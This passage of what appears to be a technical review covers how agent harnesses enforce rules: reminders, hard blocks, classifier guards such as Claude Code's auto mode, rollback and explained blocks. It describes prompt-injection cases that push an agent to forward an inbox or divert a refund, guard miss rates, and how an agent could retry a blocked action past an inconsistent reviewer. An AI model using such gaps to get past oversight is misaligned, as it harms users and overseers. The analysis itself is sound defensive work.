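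Divergence did not rise steadily in either setting, even without reminders. On τ-bench, reminders lowered average divergence by between 6% and 12%, depending on the model. A judge model also rated the customers' answers roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale for consistency with their goals and profiles. Another summary in the paper gives quite different figures for both measures, including a 31% reduction in divergence for Llama 3.1 8B instead of 7%, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

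The evidence that reminders lower the equilibrium is weaker. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6. These figures probably come from the rewriting task, since average divergence on τ-bench was only about 6. Llama 3.1 70B's equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

The fitted slopes are also a problem. With reminders, Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of −2.44, so a divergence 1 above equilibrium would be expected to fall to 1.44 below it on the next turn, then rise to about 2.1 above it. Taken literally, the slope means the swings would keep widening and never settle at 17.6. Llama 3.1 70B had slopes close to −1, which unrelated random values around a fixed average would also produce, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The data support the claim that divergence stayed within a range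 for a few turns, but they are weak evidence that anything pulls it back toward equilibrium.

Dongre and colleagues also give a bound on how far divergence can be from equilibrium:

$$|D_t-D^*|\leq \lambda^t|D_0-D^*|+\frac{\epsilon-\bar{\delta}}{1-\lambda}$$

In this formula, λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the initial distance shrinks, ε is the largest possible noise, and δ̄ is the average effect of reminders. If reminders outweigh noise, the last term is negative, and since the first term shrinks towards zero, the whole right side eventually becomes negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and a starting distance of 10, the distance after three turns would have to be at most −0.75, but a distance cannot be negative. The researchers call the bound interpretive, but it cannot literally be a bound in the case where they expect reminders to work best. Reminders move the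 equilibrium, so noise should still determine how far divergence strays from the new equilibrium.

Even with better mathematics, these results would be hard to apply to current agents. The tested models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, which are older and mostly small, and on τ-bench they played the customers instead of the agents doing the work. Using GPT-4.1 as the reference is also a problem, because a model that always writes differently from GPT-4.1 has a high divergence from the first turn, whether or not it has drifted.

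### Reminders about facts that change

An instruction such as "do not edit test files" stays the same throughout a run, but agents also need to track facts that change, such as how many files they have processed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this kind of tracking with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode off.

The model received one simple record at a time for 400 steps. It had to write a running count of the records, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag any code it had seen before. Its instructions appeared only at the start. In 20 runs without added text, it never got the count wrong.

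The model got worse at flagging repeated codes as the run went on. The chance of a first error rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model still seemed to be applying the rule, which had become harder to apply as the list of old codes grew, though the rise in errors could easily look like the instruction losing its effect. The model remained about as good as before at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. The extra errors came from codes it had seen much earlier and from new codes it wrongly flagged as repeats.

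Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs and usually stayed wrong. In shorter runs of 200 steps, it went wrong in 15 of 20. When Serval followed the irrelevant text with a sentence stating the exact last correct count, the count never went wrong. With a neutral sentence of the same length instead, it went wrong in 19 of 20 runs. The extra length or the interruption therefore probably doesn't explain the benefit, although the two sentences also differed in wording.

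A single correction was much less reliable. In 15 runs, Serval sent one correction after the model's first error. The model never returned to the right count in five runs, recovered for the rest of the run in four, recovered but later went wrong again in four, and recovered only briefly in one. The remaining run had too few steps left to judge.

The model's own history probably explains why. In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's earlier answers to make the count 10 too high. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When each later message included the correct count, all 20 returned to it within two steps. A one-time correction has to overcome the incorrect number in the model's latest answer, and if it fails, every new answer adds another incorrect number to the history.

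One reminder was enough for Ding and colleagues but not for Serval, perhaps because a fixed statement about how to behave is still true 100 messages later, while a count is out of date after one step. Claude Sonnet 5 is also far more capable than Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

Serval's exact reminders also required software that already had the right answer. A harness can easily count messages, but then it could write the count itself without relying on the model. These reminders are more useful when the harness has a fact, such as which tests are still failing, that the model needs for a decision software can't make.

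### What the extra text costs

Serval tested the most obvious fix for a fading rule, which is to repeat all the rules at every step. In all eight main runs with repeated rules, Qwen3-8B mishandled a repeated or new code within the first 25 steps, while it made no such errors that early without the repetition. The running count also went wrong in six of the eight runs. These results show that true, relevant text can do harm, but eight runs of one small model don't tell us much about frontier agents.

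Useful information also had mixed effects. When Serval listed every code the model had already seen, the model made fewer errors in spotting repeats, but its previously perfect count had errors in all 20 runs. Each list appeared only with the current message and was not kept in the history, as with Pydantic AI's default reminders. The list may have caused the counting errors by breaking the regular layout the model had been continuing. In a follow-up, irrelevant codes in the same format produced about as many runs with errors as the real list, but the comparison was too imprecise to show whether the layout was the cause.

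Li and colleagues found a different drawback. When they repeated the system prompt more often, Llama 2 70B followed it better but became less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They asked the test questions in the middle of a conversation, so some of the drop might have come from the model following a style or format instruction that didn't suit the test. For a developer, that would still be a side effect of repeating the instruction.

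A reminder can also fix one behavior without fixing another. When Ding and colleagues used only the part of their reminder about identity, the models returned to the usual assistant manner. But when asked for a single command with no explanation, they complied only about 30% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 times as long as after filler. With only the formatting example, the models complied about 95% of the time, but their manner changed little. They needed both parts to do well on both measures.

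Adding a reminder for every possible failure has limits, because small failure rates add up over many instructions just as they do over many steps. If an agent follows each of 20 instructions 98% of the time, and failures are independent, it follows all 20 about 67% of the time. Instructions may also contradict one another, or the model may give each one less attention as more are added.

The same concern applies to files such as AGENTS.md, which developers put in a code repository to give agents standing instructions. An agent might follow such a file perfectly and still do worse at the task. If the file requires running the full test suite after every edit, the agent could use up its time on tests and never finish the task. To find out whether a file helps, a developer would need to run the same tasks with and without it, and count completed tasks separately from followed instructions.

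## What hard blocking can and cannot enforce

A hard block works whether or not the model still follows its instructions, so fading and drift can't weaken it. However, somebody has to describe the forbidden action in a form that software can recognize before the action happens. That is easy for some rules and hard for others, and blocking can't enforce some rules at all.

### One email and three kinds of block

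*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use a person's email and Slack, a workplace messaging service. The user asks it to carry out a to-do list in a particular email, which tells it to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack. One of those recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent obeys and calls `send_email` with the recipient eve@evil.com and the whole inbox as the message.

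A fixed rule checks only the call's name and arguments. Progent keeps a list of the calls the agent may make and blocks any call that matches no entry. By this point the list has four entries, including one that allows Slack messages only to the user's own account. No entry allows `send_email`, so the email is never sent. The agent receives an error and goes on to post its summary, which the list allows. No model is involved in the check, so the same call and the same list always give the same result.

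A language model writes the list from the user's request, though, and proposes changes after each tool result. A planted instruction could mislead this model too, so Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether a change would allow any new calls. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while the rest need approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks like this one, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The protection still depends on whoever approves new permissions, and developers can set Progent to approve them all.

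A classifier is a model that judges whether to allow a tool call. Claude Code's auto mode shows its classifier the user's request and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that neither a planted instruction nor the agent's reasoning can lead the classifier to allow a call it should block. In this example, the classifier would see a request about a to-do list and a call that sends an entire inbox to a stranger. It would very likely block the call, even though nobody had written a rule about email. But it couldn't see the to-do list, which arrived as a tool result, so it would have less evidence that the user wanted the Slack post.

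A sandbox removes the agent's ability to take an action. If the email program runs in a sandbox that can't connect to the mail server, it can't send email to anyone, including the user's mother, because the operating system doesn't examine the recipient or the message. A sandbox with no network access would also stop the Slack post. Allowing connections to Slack would permit the post, but also messages to anyone else on Slack. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

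### Why blocking can forbid but not require

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules hard blocking can enforce. He studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and switches to "file read" when the program first reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

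Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". If a run breaks a safety property, there is a definite step by which it has done so, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. For a rule P and a run σ, with σ[..i] standing for the run's first i steps:

$$\sigma \text{ breaks } P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\ \text{every continuation of } \sigma[..i] \text{ breaks } P$$

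Hard blocking can enforce a rule like "never deploy before the tests have run". Running the tests later doesn't undo the violation, so the harness can refuse any deploy call made before they have run. Blocking can't enforce "eventually write tests", because an agent that has gone 10,000 steps without writing a test could still write one on the next step. There is never a point at which it has definitely broken the rule, and stopping it wouldn't produce a test anyway.

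A deadline sets a definite point at which the rule is broken. The harness can enforce "no more than 30 tool calls without a test" by ending the run after the thirtieth. The agent has then technically kept the rule, but the user still has no tests. Schneider points out that a deadline in seconds can't be enforced even in this weak sense, because stopping a program doesn't stop the clock.

Most harnesses refuse the single call and let the agent continue instead of ending the run. Schneider considered a similar option, notifying the program instead of stopping it, and found that this does not expand the set of enforceable rules. An agent that learns why a call failed may well do the right thing next, but because of the guidance rather than the block.

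### Refusing to let the agent finish

A partial remedy is to treat finishing as another action the harness can block. "Eventually run the tests" then becomes "never finish without running the tests", which is a safety property.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's first example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Another trigger, `agent_finish`, fires when the agent ends its task, so a developer could use it to check for a test run. Claude Code similarly has hook events for the end of a response and for marking a task as complete.

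OpenDev's check for open todo items works this way, except that it refuses only twice. A binding version would refuse every time. It still wouldn't guarantee any tests, because the agent might keep failing until it ran out of turns or money. But the run would then end visibly unfinished, which is better than a user discovering later that the tests are missing.

The harness can confirm that the test command ran after the last edit, that every test passed, and how much of the code the tests exercised, but these checks don't show that the tests would catch a real bug. A developer could have another model review the tests, but the gate would then be only as reliable as that model.

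*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. One of the paper's example rules requires any program that does anything to perform an audit eventually. The monitor lets the program continue as if its actions had succeeded, but delays their effects until the audit happens. If the audit never happens, nothing takes effect, and a run with no effects satisfies the rule. A coding harness could do something similar by having the agent edit a private copy of the project and merging the copy only after the tests pass.

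A monitor can pretend to carry out an action and watch what the program does next only if the real action can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't do this with an email to see how the program handles the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

### Rules that depend on meaning

These results all assume that the monitor can tell whether an action breaks the rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which extends Schneider's question to agents, lists this among the assumptions that may not hold for agents. Its example is a rule about whether text contains personally identifying information, which only a fallible judge can check.

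Many of the rules that people write for coding agents have no built-in control that could enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looks for such controls for the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions for Claude Code. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but when two people labelled a sample of 180 items, only about 35% of the classifier's matches held up. The classifier missed no real matches in that sample, so the true share may be closer to 6%, though the small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty.

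The classifier tended to detect a command or file that a permission rule could block and miss the rest of the condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect. A developer could enforce part of the rule with a hook that scans each commit for text that matches known key formats.

Fixed rules can enforce much more when an agent's tools are narrow. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested agents on three sets of specialized tasks, some with adversarial requests. Without guardrails, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that code could have enforced. Guardrails written in code prevented all of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as without them. Rules are easy to write for a booking tool with a date field, but hard to write for a shell, which can run almost any command.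 *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and even this guard can't determine what a shell command will do.

Whoever writes a rule also has to foresee the relevant actions. Schneider warned that his rule about files and messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way of reading a file or sending a message. A harness that blocks only listed actions lets through harmful ones that nobody foresaw, while one that allows only listed actions, as Progent does, blocks unforeseen actions even when they are harmless.

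Wang and colleagues chose the cautious default for a household robot, which may pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants. This rule protects a laptop even if nobody thought about laptops, but the robot can't fill a fish tank until somebody adds fish tanks to the list.

Language models can draft such rules, but they overlook things too. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write rules for the robot from a few examples. According to the paper's summary, 95.56% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. However, one of the paper's tables gives 95.56% as the share of hazards caught, so it is unclear how many the rules missed.

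### How often a classifier is wrong

A classifier can apply rules about meaning, but it will sometimes misapply them. Auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic published error rates for it in March 2026 and again in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with much worse results.

| Test | Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
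|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Not reported | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which Claude overstepped | 52 | 17% | Not reported |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |
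| Stress test with deliberately borderline cases | 253 | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to everyday mistakes because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. However, it is based on only 52 cases, so the range is about 10% to 30%. The range for the synthetic data leaks is much narrower, roughly 4% to 7%, but real leaks may not resemble synthetic ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes. The guard treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the guard's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

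The stress test probed this weakness by placing targets the agent was allowed to touch next to similar ones it wasn't. It measures how well the guard handles hard cases, but not how often they come up. Some of the 81% comes from actions that auto mode permits without consulting the guard. Among the actions that should have reached the guard, the miss rate was 70.3%.

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be the default because people are worse at stopping dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose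 than a developer working with real files. The comparison is convincing evidence about people who click through prompts, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Another test shows why a guard's results need to be compared with results without it. None of 720 attacks using planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

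Developers can combine the guard with fixed deny rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the guard, and neither the guard nor the user's request can override them. The guard also has its own rules, written in plain English. A user can override a "soft deny" rule by specifically requesting the action, so "force-push this branch" would permit a force-push while "clean up the repo" would not. Nothing can override a "hard deny" rule, but the guard must still recognize that an action falls under it, so it can still miss an action the rule covers.

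A user can also set a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The guard enforces it only while the message remains in the context. If compaction removes the message, the boundary may disappear too, so this kind of block can lose its effect much as an instruction can.

### The cost of blocking too much

Wang and colleagues' rules stopped their robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. They also tested rules that sent a coding agent's suspicious programs to a person for review. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless. If the rules had blocked the programs outright, about 17% of the blocks would have been mistakes. That proportion would probably be higher in ordinary work, because every prompt in the test asked for something risky.

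A guard with a very low error rate can still be wrong most of the times it blocks a call when dangerous calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, meaning that it overstepped what the user wanted, a guard with auto mode's March error rates would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous calls in 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. Roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. If one call in 100 were dangerous, only about a third of the blocks would be mistakes.

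A count of blocks is hard to interpret because it can include wrongful ones. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, include at least one denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful there. But if mistakes are independent, a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks would produce the same figure in sessions of about 26 calls, all of them harmless.

*LEANGUARD* shows a similar gap between calls blocked and harm prevented. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed something without a guard. With the guard, the harness blocked 1,702 calls across two versions of the experiment. Many were presumably repeated attempts or calls that would have changed nothing. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it returned feedback.

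Sometimes a monitor can enforce a rule only by overblocking. Schneider showed that a monitor can't enforce a ban on leaking information exactly, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. The monitor sees only the run that happened. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading a file, but then it also stops messages that reveal nothing.

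### Stopping in the middle of a change

A block can also do damage when it stops an agent partway through a task. Suppose an agent renames a column in a live database, then tries to deploy a new version of a website that uses the new name. If the guard allows the renaming but blocks the deployment, the old version of the site breaks because it still uses the old name. The guard permitted every action that ran, yet the result is worse than if the agent had finished the job or never started.

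Schneider's result explains why judging one call at a time doesn't prevent half-finished changes. A half-finished change is harmful, but the next step could repair it, so "complete the change or leave no trace" isn't a safety property. Enforcing it requires the kind of monitor Ligatti and colleagues describe, which would treat the change as a transaction, a group of actions that take effect together or not at all.

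*Cordon* (2026) applies this idea to agents. Its software treats each task as one transaction and delays irreversible effects until it can check the whole task. In the database example, it could hold back the renaming until it had also checked the deployment. In five scripted tests of undoing work, the median rollback took about 4 milliseconds, and all 15 checks on resuming afterwards passed. Five scripts are too few to show how well this works in general. Some effects also can't be delayed, such as sending an email when the rest of the task depends on the reply.

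If the effects have already happened, the harness has to undo them, which is often hard. *Atomix* (2026) points out that restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but doesn't reverse an email, a booking or an update to a remote service. Undoing only some effects can create new inconsistencies. *Planarian* (2026) describes a case where a report on the user's computer is reverted but the remote database keeps its update. The agent's context may then also describe effects that no longer exist.

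*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording everything a task writes so that the harness can restore earlier versions or, if a system doesn't keep them, run a compensating action such as cancelling a booking. The paper leaves open how much to undo and when to let the agent repair the damage itself.

Auto mode's limit on denials raises the same problem, because ending an unattended run can leave a change half finished. For changes like the one in the database example, a developer would do better to check the deployment before the renaming starts, while refusing it still does no harm.

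## Blocking a call and telling the agent why

When a harness blocks a call but lets the agent continue, the agent's next action may depend on the message it receives. Agents that get an explanation when a call is blocked often do better than agents given only instructions. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the explanation, because few experiments vary the explanation while keeping the block the same.

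### One explained block, step by step

Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* describes a chatbot, built with the Strands toolkit, that renews library books. Its five tools look up the user's card number, list the user's books, check whether the library has recalled a book, renew a book, and send a confirmation. One of the chatbot's rules is to check a book's status before renewing it.

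Suppose a user asks to renew a book and the model immediately calls `renew_book`. Before running the call, the harness passes it to a steering handler, a short function that compares the proposed call with a record of earlier ones. The handler finds no successful status check, so the harness cancels the renewal and returns the message "Check book status before renewing. Use get_book_status first, then retry." The model then calls `get_book_status`, which shows that the book is active, and calls `renew_book` again. This time the handler finds the status check, so the harness runs the renewal.

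This is an explained block, because the handler would have refused the first call again if the model had repeated it. Strands Agents' *Steering* calls this "guide". Steering handlers must give feedback when they refuse a call. They can also pause a call until a person approves it, or discard the model's reply to the user and have it write another.

The handler's messages vary in how much they help. If the call contains the wrong card number, the message includes the right one, so the model only has to copy it. If the library has recalled the book, the handler tells the agent that it can't renew the book, and retrying won't help.

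A binding check can still fail if its code is faulty. The handler printed in the post accepts a status check on any book, so an agent could check one book and renew another. If one of the checked books has been recalled, the handler also blocks renewal of every other book. And it compares card numbers only if the agent has already looked up the user's record. Tests that involve one book at a time wouldn't reveal the first two faults.

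### Five versions of the library agent

Strands Agents tested five versions of this chatbot on six scenarios, running each scenario 100 times per version. The scenarios included a recalled book, a user who gave the wrong card number, and a user who asked the agent to be rude. To pass, a run had to follow the right steps, make correct tool calls and keep an encouraging tone.

| Version | Runs passed | Average input tokens | Average output tokens |
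|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about the rules | 15.7% | 1,870 | 401 |
| Short instructions | 82.5% | 2,329 | 430 |
| Detailed written procedure | 99.8% | 9,879 | 459 |
| Steering | 100% | 3,346 | 598 |
| Fixed workflow | 80.8% | 3,116 | 1,125 |

The steering version had four handlers, including one that used a separate model to judge the agent's tone. A policy engine outside the agent enforced the rule that renewals can't exceed 30 days. But that engine doesn't explain steering's lead over short instructions, because the agent with short instructions passed all 100 runs of the scenario that tested this rule.

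Most of the failures with short instructions involved rules that software can easily check. Of the 105 failed runs, 43% skipped the status check and 40% left out the confirmation. In the 100 runs where the user gave a wrong card number, the agent failed 43 times but used the wrong number only about six times. Most of those failures must have had other causes, probably the same skipped steps.

The fixed workflow divided the renewal into set steps, each with its own agent. It enforced the order of the steps well and passed 96.6% of runs in the five renewal scenarios. But it passed only 2% of runs when the user just asked which books they had, a request that didn't need those steps.

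The results for steering and the written procedure are too close to separate. Steering failed none of its 600 runs, and the procedure failed one. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

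$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 0.5%, so steering could still fail once in every 200 runs. At that rate, an agent that handles 400 requests a day would fail about twice a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even that limit would apply only to requests like the ones in the test, because repeating one scenario 100 times reveals little about one that wasn't tested.

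Better text alone therefore raised the pass rate from 82.5% to 99.8%, and the main argument for steering over a detailed procedure is cost. Steering used 66% fewer input tokens but 30% more output tokens, which providers usually charge more for. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, steering costs about half as much as the procedure and about 40% more than short instructions. Prompt caching could remove much of the cost difference between steering and the procedure, because the procedure is the same text at the start of every request. The post also doesn't state whether steering's token totals include the model that judges tone.

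This test can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the block, because steering added both, along with the tone judge. The toolkit's developers ran the test, and they don't say which model the agent used. A stronger model might follow the short instructions nearly every time, leaving little for steering to improve.

### Letting a repeated call through

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested blocks of different strengths. Its agents followed multi-step procedures using tools with uninformative names that did simple arithmetic. In one task, the agent had to get a list of numbers, pass each even number to `tool_b` and each odd one to `tool_c`, then add up the results with `tool_d`. For the list 8, 2 and 46, the right sequence was three calls to `tool_b` and one to `tool_d`. The study used 12 kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, and the longest required 50 calls.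 Seven models each completed 360 runs in each of three settings.

The software that generated each task also generated its rules, such as which tools the agent had to call and in what order. Each rule had a weight, and the compliance score was the share of the total weight that the run satisfied:

$$C=1-\frac{\text{weight of broken rules}}{\text{weight of all rules}}$$

For example, one task's rules had a total weight of 46.5, so breaking one rule of weight 4 about the order of calls would lower the score to 0.91.

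In the baseline setting, the harness only scored the run afterwards. With "block-and-warn", it cancelled any call that broke a rule and sent a warning, but it let the call through if the model immediately repeated it exactly, so the block was advisory. With "soft-block", the harness also cancelled the call and sent the model the reason, but it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Rules requiring something to happen eventually affected only the final score, because blocking can't enforce them.

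| Model | Compliance, baseline | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct answers, baseline | Correct answers, block-and-warn | Correct answers, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
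| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Mean | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.747 | 65.5% | 67.4% | 52.4% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Compliance fell slightly for the other two, both Qwen models, which had the highest compliance to begin with. Soft-block gave the lowest compliance for three models, although the paper's text says four.

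Some of the gain in compliance is built in, because the harness blocked calls using the same rules that determined the score. Correct answers are a more independent measure, and those results are much less encouraging. The mean rose by about two percentage points under block-and-warn, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved a lot. The other five models got worse, by an average of about 10 points. Two of those declines are small enough to be chance, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop from 94.4% to 71.1% is too large for that. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that block-and-warn helps most models on both measures, but their figures don't support this for correct answers.

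DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compliance rose even as its answers got worse. At baseline, it usually reached the right answer without following the required order. Blocking probably made it take more steps, which gave it more chances to make a mistake, and it had a limited number of tool calls in which to finish. Whether the added compliance is worth the lost accuracy depends on the rule. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a medical agent that recommends the right treatment without checking whether the patient can safely take it. Few hospitals would want to use an agent that skips this check.

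Agents rarely used the loophole in block-and-warn, repeating the identical call after only 2.4% of the roughly 135,000 violations recorded across all the models. The rate was highest for calls with the wrong arguments, at 4.1%, and lowest for calls that took the wrong branch of a procedure, at 0.2%. The advisory stop was therefore almost as binding in practice as a hard block. The gap between block-and-warn and soft-block probably comes mainly from ending the run, which cuts off agents that might still have recovered. Testing this would require a fourth setting that refused every violation but never ended the run.

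The study counted an agent as listening even if it responded with a slightly different call that broke the same rule, so the low rate of identical repeats doesn't mean that agents understood the warnings. Runs averaged about 54 violations, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B accounted for most of them. That model seems to have kept trying new forbidden calls instead of repeating old ones.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a less drastic way to deal with an agent that doesn't recover. A guard returns specific feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter, and lets the agent retry a set number of times. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full history of the run. This prevents endless retries, but somebody has to be available to respond.

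### Feedback instead of ending the run

Ending the run is especially wasteful when an attacker has planted an instruction in a legitimate task. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. Her list of transactions contains a note in which an attacker, Eve, tells the agent to send the money to her instead. If the agent tries to pay Eve, MetaPermit blocks the transfer and warns the agent that the recipient doesn't match Alice's request. The agent can then pay Bob. Ending the run would also have protected Alice's money, but Bob wouldn't have got his refund.

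*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared these two responses using the same guard model, TS-Guard. TS-Guard reads the run so far and a proposed call, writes a short analysis, and judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe. In one condition, LlamaFirewall ended the run when the guard detected an attack. In the other, called TS-Flow, the harness gave the agent the guard's output and let it continue.

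They tested both on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB). The ASB rows below cover direct attacks. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

| Test and agent | No guard | Guard ends the run | Guard gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 56.2% / 26.9% | 1.0% / 20.8% | 1.2% / 42.8% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6% / 42.6% | 1.1% / 36.5% | 1.8% / 42.7% |
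| ASB, GPT-4o | 82.3% / 12.5% | 5.5% / 2.8% | 6.8% / 18.9% |
| ASB, Qwen2.5-14B | 95.3% / 18.8% | 5.8% / 4.0% | 7.3% / 30.0% |

Blocking a call and telling the agent why stopped nearly as many attacks as ending the run, and the agents completed many more of their tasks. In three of the four rows, they also completed considerably more than with no guard, presumably because attacks no longer diverted them. Adding text without a guard stopped far fewer attacks. A "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted text, lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo only from 56.2% to 54.1%.

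These results are a good argument against ending the run at the first sign of an attack. They are weaker evidence for explaining a blocked call to the agent, because an agent that receives feedback also gets to keep working. It might have completed just as many tasks if the harness had refused the call without explanation and let it continue. LlamaFirewall also used a second filter on incoming text, which could have ended some runs that TS-Guard would have allowed. Both agents are old models, and newer ones resist planted instructions much better, as the tests of Claude Code without auto mode showed, so any guard may help them less.

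Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, uses a similar approach in ordinary work. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that reviews any action not already covered by the tool's sandbox or list of permitted commands. If the model blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can then narrow the action or choose a different tool. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewing model can open files before deciding. This helps with a command like `python script.py`, whose effect depends on the script's contents.

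Cursor reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. It adds that agents can continue more safely after most blocks. These are the company's own early figures, and it gives no number for how often agents recover or how often the blocks were mistaken. It also doesn't compare blocks that carry an explanation with blocks that don't. The two percentages can't be compared because the first is a share of actions and the second is a share of chats.

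While testing the reviewer, Cursor's developers looked for actions that it judged inconsistently, for example by allowing the same one six times in ten. They took this as a sign that its instructions were too vague. Inconsistency also means that an agent can get a blocked action past the reviewer by retrying it, which wouldn't work against a fixed rule. If each judgment were independent, an agent that tried the action in this example up to three times would get it through with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

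### Changing only the explanation

Mou and colleagues also tested how much the agent needs to be told by giving Qwen2.5-14B either the guard's full output, including its explanation, or only its safety rating. Attacks planted in tool results in ASB succeeded 86.5% of the time with no guard, 26.0% with the rating alone, and 7.0% with the full output. The agent completed 52.3%, 52.5% and 58.1% of its tasks, respectively. The rating alone produced most of the reduction in successful attacks, but only the full output noticeably improved task completion.

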